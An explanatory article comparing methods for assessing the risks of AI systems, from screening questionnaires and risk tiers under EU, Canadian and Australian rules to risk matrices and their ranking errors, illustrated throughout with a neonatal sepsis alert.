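# Comparing risk assessment methods for AI systems: qualitative screening versus formal hazard analysis

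## The parts of a risk assessment

Risk assessment means finding out how a product or activity could cause harm, estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers developed many of its methods for weapons, aircraft and nuclear power plants. Companies, hospitals and public agencies now apply those methods to AI systems, alongside newer and much quicker tools such as questionnaires. The methods share a few concepts, but different professions use the same words to mean different things.

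### A sepsis alert for preterm infants

A medical warning system illustrates these concepts. Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that newborns catch from their surroundings after the first week of life, and preterm infants are especially prone to it. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests detect it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often give antibiotics when they only suspect sepsis, and these drugs have side effects.

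Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues in the Netherlands designed an algorithm to warn of sepsis in infants earlier, described in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (2023). They trained it on hospital records of 292 infants with sepsis and 1,497 matched controls. It uses only minute-by-minute heart rate and oxygen saturation, with no laboratory results. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used the alert as a case study in hazard analysis in *From Silos to Systems* and describe it as a linear regression. The published results are for logistic regression, a related method that converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference is small for a safety analyst, because a person can see how much each input contributes in both methods.

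The users are physicians on a neonatal ward. The alert can warn of high risk, but a clinician decides whether to order a blood culture, make a diagnosis or prescribe. When Rismani and colleagues did their analysis, the system was running in "shadow mode", in which it produced predictions for research while clinicians treated patients without it.

A sepsis alarm for infants can miss a case, by warning too late or not at all, or give a false alarm about an infant who does not have sepsis. A missed case can be fatal because there is little time to treat sepsis. False alarms lead to needless tests and antibiotics, and if they are frequent, clinicians start to ignore the alerts or switch them off, which causes more missed cases.

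A lower alarm threshold catches more infections but disturbs the ward more often. In a simulation on past records, van den Berg and colleagues found that the algorithm could detect at least 47% of infections before clinicians suspected them while staying within three alarms a day, the limit they set to avoid alarm fatigue. Doctors would have had to spot the rest, up to 53%, without an early warning, as they do now. Overall, the model was moderately good at telling infected infants from controls. At the moment of clinical suspicion, it would give an infected infant a higher score than a control about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

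### From risk source to harm

The chain that leads to harm starts with a risk source, which is anything that can give rise to harm, alone or together with other conditions. For the sepsis alert, one risk source is a set of training records in which someone has marked infected infants as healthy. A hazard is a state or condition that can lead to harm, such as an alert in use that underestimates the danger for certain infants. The next step is an event, such as one of those infants developing sepsis without the alarm sounding. If nobody notices in time, the infant is harmed.

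Likelihood is how probable or frequent a harmful event is, and impact (which some tools call "consequence" or "severity") is how severe the harm is if the event happens. A likelihood means little unless the assessor states which event it describes, and assessors can easily attach it to the wrong one. For example, silent alarms must be far more common than deaths from silent alarms, because clinicians are watching the infants anyway.

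The term "hazard" varies most in meaning. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the source of risk. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how people, organisations and software control one another, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The same mislabelled records can therefore be a hazard under the first definition and the cause of a hazard under the second.

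People assessing general-purpose AI models often treat the risk source as if it were the whole risk. A model that can write working attack code is a risk source. Before anyone suffers harm, an attacker has to use the model, pick a target and get past the target's defences, and the intrusion has to do damage. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published risk estimates for advanced AI stop at measuring what models can do. They argue that a capability score can feed into a risk estimate but cannot replace it.

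### What can happen, how likely, how bad

Much later work builds on a definition that two American risk consultants published during the controversy over nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is that, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

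$$R=\{(s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i)\},\quad i=1,2,\dots,N$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ is the damage it does. The pairs $(s_i, x_i)$, without the probabilities, describe the hazard. Their example is the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is large in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent minor harm the same score. Suppose that, for each infant admitted, the sepsis alert has a 0.001 probability of a fatal missed case, counted as 1,000 units of damage, and a 0.5 probability of a false alarm with needless antibiotics, counted as 2 units. Both products equal 1, but no hospital would treat the two as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick instead ordered the scenarios by damage and added up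 the probabilities from the worst end. If the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, the chance of at least 1,000 units of damage is 0.001 and the chance of at least 2 units is 0.501. Plotting these figures for many scenarios gives a "risk curve" on which the rare disaster remains visible.

They also separated two meanings of "probability". They called the result of repeated trials a frequency and used "probability" for a degree of belief, which they defined with a lottery. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you have that a blind draw from 1,000 numbered coupons will give 632 or less. This lets an analyst put a number on an event that has never happened, but the number depends on what the analyst knows. The risk theorist Aven (2010) therefore adds to the description of a risk the background knowledge and assumptions behind each probability. This is worthwhile because a figure of 1% based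 on ten years of ward records deserves more weight than the same figure based on one afternoon's discussion.

A list of scenarios leaves out any that nobody has thought of, an objection critics had raised against a well-known study of reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability to assign it given the evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has occurred yet. This makes the analyst admit that the list is incomplete, but it helps less with a new technology, where a few years without such an event are weak evidence.

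### Two standard definitions

Two international standards define risk differently, which leads to different lists of risks. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is written for product safety. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, is for organisations of any kind and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad.

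For the sepsis alert, ISO 31000 covers many more outcomes than Guide 51. Rismani and colleagues listed the losses that people around the system would want to avoid: loss of life or injury, lost time, damage to a physician's reputation, breaches of patient privacy, and poor quality of care or technology. Only loss of life or injury clearly falls within Guide 51. Under ISO 31000, all of them can count if the hospital has corresponding objectives, and so can an unexpected benefit such as shorter stays on the ward.

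Writers on advanced AI tend to prefer Guide 51. Touzet and colleagues find ISO 31000 too concerned with risks to the organisation itself, when the developer of an AI system may be putting everyone else at risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, borrow the stages of their process from ISO 31000 and give priority to Guide 51 for content. The preference makes sense for safety, but it has a price. Breaches of privacy and unfair treatment are among the commonest complaints about AI systems, and an assessor who keeps to Guide 51's definition of harm will leave many of them out. (The wording of ISO 31000 may yet change: ISO is preparing a third edition, and the comment period on the ISO committee's draft closed on 1 March 2026.)

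ISO/IEC Guide 51 also makes the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a missed case, exposure means that an infant with sepsis is on a ward that relies on the alert. The hazardous event is the alert's failure to fire. The chance of avoiding harm depends largely on whether the clinician notices the infection without help. In shadow mode, the model can make all the same errors with almost no risk to patients, because no treatment depends on it. Once the ward starts using it, exposure begins, and clinicians may watch less closely for infection themselves as they come to trust the alert.

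### Identifying, analysing and evaluating

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Assessors first identify the risk sources, the possible events and their consequences, and any existing controls. They then analyse how likely and how severe the consequences are. Finally, they evaluate the result against criteria for what is acceptable, which the organisation should have set beforehand. Guide 51, however, includes hazard identification in "risk analysis", so a "completed risk analysis" may cover one of these steps or two.

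Few methods are equally good for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. A risk matrix, a coloured grid of likelihood against impact, helps with analysis and evaluation but not with identification. Most of the work in a formal hazard analysis goes into identifying risks.

Evaluation also needs criteria, which no method can calculate. The limit of three alarms a day is one, and it depends on what staff will put up with. A hospital would also have to decide how many missed infections are too many. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk by reference to "the current values of society", which makes the limit a matter of judgement.

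### Words, scores and numbers

The US standards agency NIST distinguishes three ways to estimate likelihood and impact. A qualitative assessment uses categories without numbers. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell says its results are generally adjectives, such as small, or bigger than some other risk. A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions hold outside the assessment, so a probability of 0.04 is always twice a probability of 0.02. A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins, scales or representative numbers that do not carry over to other contexts.

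A missed case might therefore be rated "unlikely", scored 2 out of 5, or given a probability of 0.001 per admission. Like the word, the score is ordinal, meaning that it gives order but not distance, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Touzet and colleagues cite Britain's National Risk Register as an example of a semi-quantitative method. The register places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a single grid, using standard scores for impact and bands of probability.

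The 47% figure for the sepsis alert is properly quantitative, but it measures early detection rather than harm. To estimate the probability of death or injury, an analyst would also need to know how often infants on the ward develop sepsis, how often clinicians catch the cases the alert misses, and how delayed detection affects the infants.

### Two dimensions

Risk assessment methods differ in how systematically the analyst looks for causes and in how numerical the estimate is. These dimensions are separate, so qualitative screening and formal hazard analysis are not opposite ends of a single scale on which rigour and the use of numbers increase together.

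| Method | Where the analyst looks for causes | Form of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Screening questionnaire | A fixed set of questions | A risk tier, sometimes from a points score |
| Risk matrix | Nowhere: the risks come from elsewhere | Categories, scores or bands of numbers |
| Capability threshold | Listed dangerous abilities of a model | Test results for ability; harm mostly in words |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each part and the ways it can fail | Usually ranked scores |
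| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Each function, with guide words such as "more" or "reverse" | None, or categories |
| Fault tree | Backwards from one unwanted event | None, or probabilities where data allow |
| Event tree | Forwards from one initiating event | None, or probabilities where data allow |
| Bow-tie diagram | Both sides of a central event | Mostly words |
| STPA | Control and feedback among people, organisations and software | None |
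| Probabilistic risk model | Each step of chosen scenarios | Probabilities and amounts of harm |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) shows most clearly that methods don't fit on a single scale from qualitative to formal. It is formal, in that the analyst follows a prescribed procedure through a model of the system and records the results, but it produces no probabilities. With a risk matrix, somebody can write "2% a year" in a cell without having asked what would cause the event. A probabilistic model is both formal and quantitative, but only for the scenarios its builders chose.

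Touzet and colleagues argue for joining the two dimensions because estimates without scenarios give an incomplete picture, and scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. The second claim holds when money or staff are short and someone must choose which danger to address first. It is weaker when the remedy takes little money or staff time. In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues found that developers might settle the design without timely advice from clinicians. A hospital can arrange that advice without knowing how likely someone would be to die without it.

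### Why AI strains every method

Traditional hazard analysis starts from a design. An engineer can list the parts of a pump and how each may fail, because other engineers chose those parts for a purpose. Developers of advanced AI models have no such design to work from. Touzet and colleagues explain that training fits billions or trillions of internal values to data, and that the resulting behaviour is hard to trace to any component. There is also little historical data for calculating frequencies, so assessors have to rely on expert judgement to estimate probabilities.

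Open-ended use makes the scope of an assessment hard to define. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with a text-to-image platform. "Use of the demo" was too vague for deciding which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed the scope to making and publishing a particular output, such as a video storyboard. Ziosi and colleagues note that the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models vary with the prompt, the attached tools and the surrounding software, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Most existing standards for AI risk management date from when AI systems had narrower purposes.

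Harm also depends on the setting, even when the model and its accuracy stay the same. Physicians who are free to disregard the sepsis alert can treat it as one source of advice among several. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alert in effect directs their decisions, and a false alarm is much harder to stop. The sepsis alert is otherwise easy to assess because it has a handful of readable inputs and a single purpose. A general-purpose model that can help with a cyberattack has neither, and its developer may never learn who the attacker or the target was.

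## Screening questionnaires and risk tiers

A large hospital or government department may run hundreds of AI systems, from grammar checkers to sepsis alerts, and it does not have the staff to give each one a full hazard analysis. Instead, it can screen them by having someone fill in a short questionnaire about each system. The answers determine the system's risk tier, such as low, medium or high, and each tier carries set obligations.

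Most screening tools convert answers into a risk tier using one of three rules. Under a listed-use rule, lawmakers or regulators name the uses they consider risky, and a system intended for one of them goes into the high tier. A points rule gives each answer a value and sets the tier by the total. Under a worst-rating rule, assessors rate several risks separately, and the whole system gets the highest rating. The European Union, Canada and the Australian federal government use different rules, so the same system can end up in different tiers.

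### Listed uses: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the classification rules, which give two routes into that category. The product route covers an AI system that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those covering lifts, toys and medical devices. The system is high-risk if the product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

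The other route depends on whether a system's use is listed in Annex III, which specifies particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that many AI systems in those sectors are still not high-risk, because the annex covers specified uses and not whole sectors.

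A system on the Annex III list can still get out if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
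- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which always stays high-risk. A program that turns job applications into a standard table might qualify as procedural. One that recommends whom to interview would not count as preparatory under the Commission's draft guidance, which, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, rules out anything that produces a specific recommendation.

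The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides whether an exception applies. The law firm Freshfields says this lets providers "self-declare" that a listed system is not high-risk. A provider that does so must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request.

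The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit a provider's ability to avoid a high-risk classification through how it describes its system. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If those materials present a system as useful for almost anything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended too. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not change the classification if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the date for a final version.

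Under this rule, lawmakers have already judged likelihood and impact for a whole category of systems. The provider only has to work out whether its system belongs to that category, and nobody estimates either one for the individual system. This makes the rule fairly predictable, but it also puts a carefully built recruitment system in the same tier as a recklessly built one.

The test for a safety component does require some thought about causes. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. Failure includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and performance that drifts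 over time. To apply the test, a provider has to know what happens when the system fails, but Article 6 contains no method for finding out.

The sepsis alert would take the product route. If a company sells it as a medical device that an outside body has to assess, it is high-risk, and the company can establish this without considering how an infant might be harmed. The Commission had proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's full rules, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them in. This could still change. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), a separate proposal to revise the device laws would make those laws the main framework.

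### The EU timetable after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both sets of rules shortly before the first was due to begin.

| Route | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

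The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one of the standards for high-risk systems as published, the one on quality management.

The duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union applies this rule by type and model, so a company that sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives the maker of a sepsis alert a reason to keep an old design even when a better one is available.

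### Points: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. The questions about risk cover six areas: the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. Answers add points to a score, and the score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including peer review and human involvement in decisions.

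A second group of questions covers mitigation measures, such as consultation, data quality checks, procedural fairness and privacy. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool lowers the raw risk score by 15%; otherwise the score is unchanged.

Suppose, with invented totals, that a system scores 112 out of 200 risk points. That is 56%, which is Level III. The department then earns 48 of 60 mitigation points, exactly 80%, so the risk score falls by 15%:

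$$112 \times 0.85 = 95.2, \qquad \frac{95.2}{200} = 47.6\%$$

The system is now at Level II, but with 47 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III. A single point, perhaps for one more consultation, therefore changes the department's obligations.

The deduction also isn't tied to any particular danger. A department can earn its mitigation points for privacy and consultation without addressing the main way the system could hurt someone. The risk points have a similar problem, since several mild answers can offset a severe one. But a total rises as moderate problems accumulate, which a worst-rating rule doesn't capture. Departments also have to publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can see the answers as well as the level.

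### The worst rating: Australia's impact assessment tool

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a tool for federal agencies on 1 December 2025, after testing a draft with volunteer agencies in 2024. It requires agencies to apply the tool to new uses of AI by 15 December 2026.

An official first decides whether the proposed use is in scope. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) contains five criteria, any one of which is enough:

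- the use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm;
- it will materially influence administrative decisions;
- the public may interact with it directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review;
- its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified information;
- the Digital Transformation Agency has declared it an elevated risk.

Screening excludes incidental uses such as grammar checks. Officials should look carefully at uses in health, recruitment, policing and several other areas, although these uses are not automatically high-risk.

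An assessing officer then describes the problem, the AI's purpose, the non-AI alternatives, the people affected and the expected benefits. This officer may be a risk specialist or a project officer from the part of the agency that wants the system. Another officer approves the assessment. Consulting outside experts is optional.

The officer then rates inherent risk, which is the risk with the agency's existing safeguards in place but before it adds new ones. For each of eight risks, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence and reads the rating from a risk matrix. Each rating needs a short written explanation. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* guidance, people who disagree or are unsure should choose the higher rating. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating.

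The risk rating determines what oversight a system needs. Under the policy requirements in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, a medium rating requires an agency to consider oversight by a board or senior executive, and a high rating makes that oversight compulsory. For a high-risk use, the agency must also report the use internally, with its reasons, the proposed safeguards and the residual risk. If the agency goes ahead, it must notify the Digital Transformation Agency and review the system at least every 12 months.

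The "choose the higher" instruction and the worst-rating rule both push results upwards. Suppose all eight risks are low, and the officer has an independent 5% chance of overrating each one. The chance of overrating the whole system is then $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%. That may be a reasonable trade-off for catching dangerous systems, but an agency that rates too many harmless systems high will have less time for those that need attention.

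### Running the sepsis alert through the Australian tool

If an Australian federal agency wanted to use the sepsis alert, the alert would be in scope for at least two reasons, because its failure could seriously harm a patient and because it processes health records. The table gives one plausible set of consequence levels, based on the wording in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*. The five levels are insignificant, minor, moderate, major and severe.

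| Risk | What it could mean for the alert | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Less accessible or inclusive services | Little, as clinicians use the alert and families do not | Insignificant |
| Unfair discrimination | More missed infections in some groups of infants | Moderate |
| Stereotyping | No obvious route | Insignificant |
| Harm to people, businesses or the environment | A fatal missed case, or needless antibiotics | Major |
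| Privacy | A leak of a small number of infants' records | Minor |
| Security of the data | Unauthorised access to the same records | Minor |
| Security of the system itself | A limited breach through a software flaw | Minor |
| Public confidence in government | Criticism after a missed case | Moderate |

The row on harm is hard to fill in because its descriptions combine how many people are affected with how badly. The Digital Transformation Agency describes a minor consequence as "isolated incidents mildly affecting the public" and a major one as "significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage". One infant's death fits neither description because it is severe but isolated. An officer who follows the instruction to choose the higher rating will pick major, and this row will then decide the tier by itself unless the likelihood is low enough for the matrix to lower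 the result.

A points score would treat the same answers differently. If insignificant counts as 0 and severe as 4, the eight consequences add up to 10 out of a possible 32, or 31%. That would be Level II, the second lowest, on Canada's bands. The severity levels are ordinal, so adding them is questionable, and Canada's real questions are different. The possible death of an infant contributes only 3 of the 10 points, and the two zeros, for risks that hardly apply to a medical alarm, lower the percentage.

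The agency would learn from a high rating that the alert needs senior oversight because of the potential harm to patients, but not what to fix. The rating would be the same whether a missed case came from mislabelled training records, a threshold set too high, a loose sensor or a clinician who had muted the alarm. Officers must explain the main factors behind each rating and consider failure and misuse, so a good officer may well write down some of these causes. But the tool has no procedure for finding them, and an officer who has never worked on a neonatal ward could easily miss the muted alarm.

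A further difficulty is that the definition of inherent risk takes existing safeguards as given. The main safeguard here is the clinicians' own watchfulness, which may weaken once they trust the alert. An officer could raise this in the written explanation, but would have to notice it first.

### New South Wales stops asking for a risk rating

The Australian state of New South Wales used to have its agencies judge the level of risk themselves. It replaced that framework in February 2026, according to GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026). In the NSW Government's *AI for public servants*, Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI said the state made the change because the old assessment took more than 40 hours and considerable expert help, even for low-risk uses, and because it wanted a less subjective method.

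Officials now answer 16 questions on matters such as the system's autonomy, the data it uses and the kinds of decisions it influences. A spreadsheet converts the answers into a low, medium or high risk rating. A longer toolkit covering specific risks and controls is used only for systems with higher ratings. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* describes the reduction in time as "from days to less than 30 minutes", while Ward gives 15 minutes for the questionnaire.

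The state's example is a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. It counts as high-risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. It therefore needs privacy, legal and cybersecurity reviews, and goes to the state's AI Review Committee. Under what appears to be the earlier version, described by Australian Government Architecture, agencies went to the committee only if the risk was still high after all safeguards. With the change, a team can no longer avoid the committee by being optimistic about its safeguards.

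Neither announcement explains the scoring logic, so the tool may add up points, react to particular answers or do both. In any case, the result still depends on judgement. The designers made some of the judgements in advance when they chose the questions and the scoring, which at least gives every agency the same rule. The teams make the rest when they answer the questions. For example, a team could describe the sepsis alert as advisory even if hospital policy obliges clinicians to follow it, and the spreadsheet would still score that answer.

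### Who answers the questions

The teams that fill in screening forms usually want the system to go ahead. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that these teams tend to rate risks too low. People are generally optimistic about their own projects, and they stick too closely to the first estimate they hear. A high rating may also delay the launch or raise costs. Teams often lack someone who understands both AI and risk. At a hospital, for example, the clinicians may know little about models, and the data scientists may know little about risk assessment.

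Murphy and Matthews propose a remedy similar to the one in New South Wales, but more detailed. They break likelihood and impact into 64 factors that someone can document or check. For example, an assessor would record whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how diverse the affected population is, rather than estimate the chance of a bias incident directly. The factors then contribute to an additive score. Murphy and Matthews support this approach with research showing that people judge uncertain events better when they break the question into parts.

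The approach should make answers harder to slant and easier for an auditor to challenge. However, the things that are easiest to check may have little to do with harm. For example, "documentation depth" is one of its likelihood factors, yet a thoroughly documented sepsis model can still miss half the infections on a ward. Checkable answers are useful, but someone has to show that they predict harm.

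Separate approval, publication and registration also put some pressure on the team to answer accurately, but they work best against answers that are plainly false. A reviewer who sees only the form is unlikely to spot a danger that nobody wrote down.

### Risks outside the list, and answers given too early

A fixed list of questions gives every system the same minimum coverage, which helps when assessors are inexperienced. It also steers them towards the risks its designers had in mind. The Australian list has two questions about security, both about breaches of the agency's own data and systems. Suppose an agency gives staff a general-purpose model that can write attack code, and one of them uses it against another organisation. The broad question on harm covers this, and the guidance mentions malicious use, but no question leads the officer through how an attack might happen.

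The EU's list of uses leaves a wider gap here, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose and few providers intend their models for cyberattacks. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which are based on what the models can do, have to cover much of what the list leaves out. The European Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but that helps only after someone has recognised the danger.

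Teams may also have to answer screening questions before they know the answers. Australian agencies have to begin their assessment at the design stage, when the system is still easy to change. But the team behind a sepsis alert might not yet know how many false alarms the ward would tolerate, or whether clinicians could ignore the alert, so its answers would describe a plan. The Digital Transformation Agency therefore tells teams to revise their answers when data sources, functions or user groups change, and the assessment has to be final before deployment. Agencies must check it again after any material change, and should watch for changes that a supplier makes unprompted.

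New South Wales also intends its questionnaire to be used repeatedly, from first idea to deployment, which is realistic because the form takes half an hour. Few teams would repeat a 40-hour assessment each time the design changed. In *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, iTnews understands that older systems need no new assessment if their scope, risk and features are much the same, so a system whose old self-rating was too low could keep that rating.

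### What the saved time is worth

A department with 200 AI systems would need 8,000 hours to assess them all under the old New South Wales framework, at 40 hours each. Screening them at half an hour each would take 100 hours. If 20 turned out to be high-risk and the department spent 40 hours on each of those, the total would be 900 hours. It could spend several times as long on those 20 and still save time overall. Non-specialists can do most of the screening, which frees experts to assess systems such as a sepsis alert instead of spending a week on a meeting-notes tool.

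The calculation assumes that the 180 systems that skipped the longer work were low-risk. The head of the state's Office for AI refers to "extensive testing across multiple agencies", but the government's announcements give only the time saved, not the results of those tests.

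## Risk matrices and how they rank

A risk matrix has ordinal categories of likelihood along one side and of impact along the other. The assessor picks one of each and reads the rating from the cell where they meet. The designer of the matrix has already decided how likelihood and impact trade off, for example whether a rare disaster should rate higher than a frequent minor problem. An officer who assesses the sepsis alert with the Australian tool takes eight ratings from such a table and may never think about that trade-off.

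### The Australian matrix

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s 2025 page *Risk assessment for use of AI* sets out a five-by-five matrix for Australian government agencies. The percentages come from the DTA's *Risk consequence rating advice*, which accompanied the pilot version of the tool.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
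| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

All 25 ratings match those in the 2024 pilot, which appear in the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*. The agency's *AI impact assessment tool* describes the current tool, whose matrix is in a Word template. Officers should take their ratings from that matrix.

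Eleven of the 25 cells in the Australian matrix are medium, including two in opposite corners. A rare, severe risk, such as a small chance of profound harm across the country, gets the same rating as an almost certain, insignificant one, such as a constant glitch that hurts nobody. No rare risk can get a high rating, however bad the outcome. A clinical safety matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* similarly gives a score of 3 out of 5 to both a catastrophe with very low likelihood and a minor consequence with very high likelihood.

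The likelihood bands look precise, but the Digital Transformation Agency ties them to "the foreseeable future" and names no period. An officer also has to decide whose risk to rate. Suppose that the sepsis alert has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a death for each infant admitted, and that the ward admits 500 infants a year (both figures are invented). For one infant the event is rare, and with a major consequence the rating is medium. For the ward over a year, the chance of at least one such death is

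$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39$$

which is "possible", and the rating becomes high. Neither officer has made a mistake, and the alert is the same in both cases.

### A ranking error

Two invented AI systems show how the matrix can put risks in the wrong order. System A has a 60% chance of harming 100 people, which an officer classes as a major consequence. A 60% chance is at the very top of the "possible" band, so the rating is high. (At 61% it would be "likely", and still high.) System B has a 1% chance of harming 100,000 people. That is rare and severe, so the rating is medium. The expected harm, meaning the probability multiplied by the number of people, is

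$$A: 0.60\times 100=60 \qquad B: 0.01\times 100{,}000=1{,}000$$

An agency that deals with high ratings first would start with system A, although the expected harm from system B is about 17 times as large. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to ranking by expected harm doesn't justify the matrix's ranking here, because they were worried that a rare disaster would be overlooked.

The error comes from open-ended categories. The "rare" row covers both a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, which differ by a factor of 40,000. The "severe" column covers both harm to thousands of people and harm to millions. Risk analysts use the term range compression for giving identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. When this happens for both likelihood and severity, a larger risk can rank below a smaller one, which is called rank reversal or risk inversion.

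### What Cox showed

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) made range compression and rank reversal well known. Its mathematical analysis found that a typical matrix correctly and unambiguously compares only a small share of randomly chosen hazard pairs, for example less than 10%. A comparison is unambiguous only if every risk that could sit in one cell is larger than every risk that could sit in the other. If risks fell evenly across the 25 cells of the Australian matrix, about 35% of pairs would fail this test because they share a rating, and many others would fail because their cells' possible values overlap.

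*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) works through one of Cox's examples of rank reversal, which compares two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, while the ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating and so a higher risk rating. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The severity scale applies to a single spill, and the matrix cannot show how quickly small spills add up.

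Cox also concluded that an organisation can't use the ratings to decide where to spend money on safeguards. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of causing major harm to 100 people, and a safeguard cuts this to 31%. The expected number of people harmed falls from 90 to 31, but the rating in the Australian matrix stays high. If another safeguard then cuts the chance from 31% to 30%, the expected number falls by only one, but the rating drops to medium. This gives managers who want better ratings a reason to focus on risks just above a boundary.

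### When a coin toss does better

Cox's harshest result is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe risks tend to be less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a four-cell matrix. A risk that is low on both scales is rated low, one that is high on both is rated high, and any other risk is rated medium. Cox then assumed that frequency falls in a straight line as severity rises.

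To put numbers on it, let both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and let frequency $f$ and severity $s$ always add up to 0.75. The size of the risk is

$$R=f\times s=s(0.75-s)$$

This product is largest in the middle of the line, at $s=0.375$, and shrinks to zero at both ends. Risks on the line with severity between 0.25 and 0.5 fall in the low cell, and their $R$ is at least 0.125. The rest of the line falls in the medium cells, where $R$ is below 0.125. Every risk on the line rated medium is therefore smaller than every risk on it rated low.

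An assessor who trusts this matrix will get every comparison between a risk rated low and a risk rated medium wrong. If the risks lie evenly along the line, a third are rated low and two thirds medium, so four pairs in nine contain one of each. In the other five, the ratings tie and the assessor has to guess. The assessor therefore picks the larger risk about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

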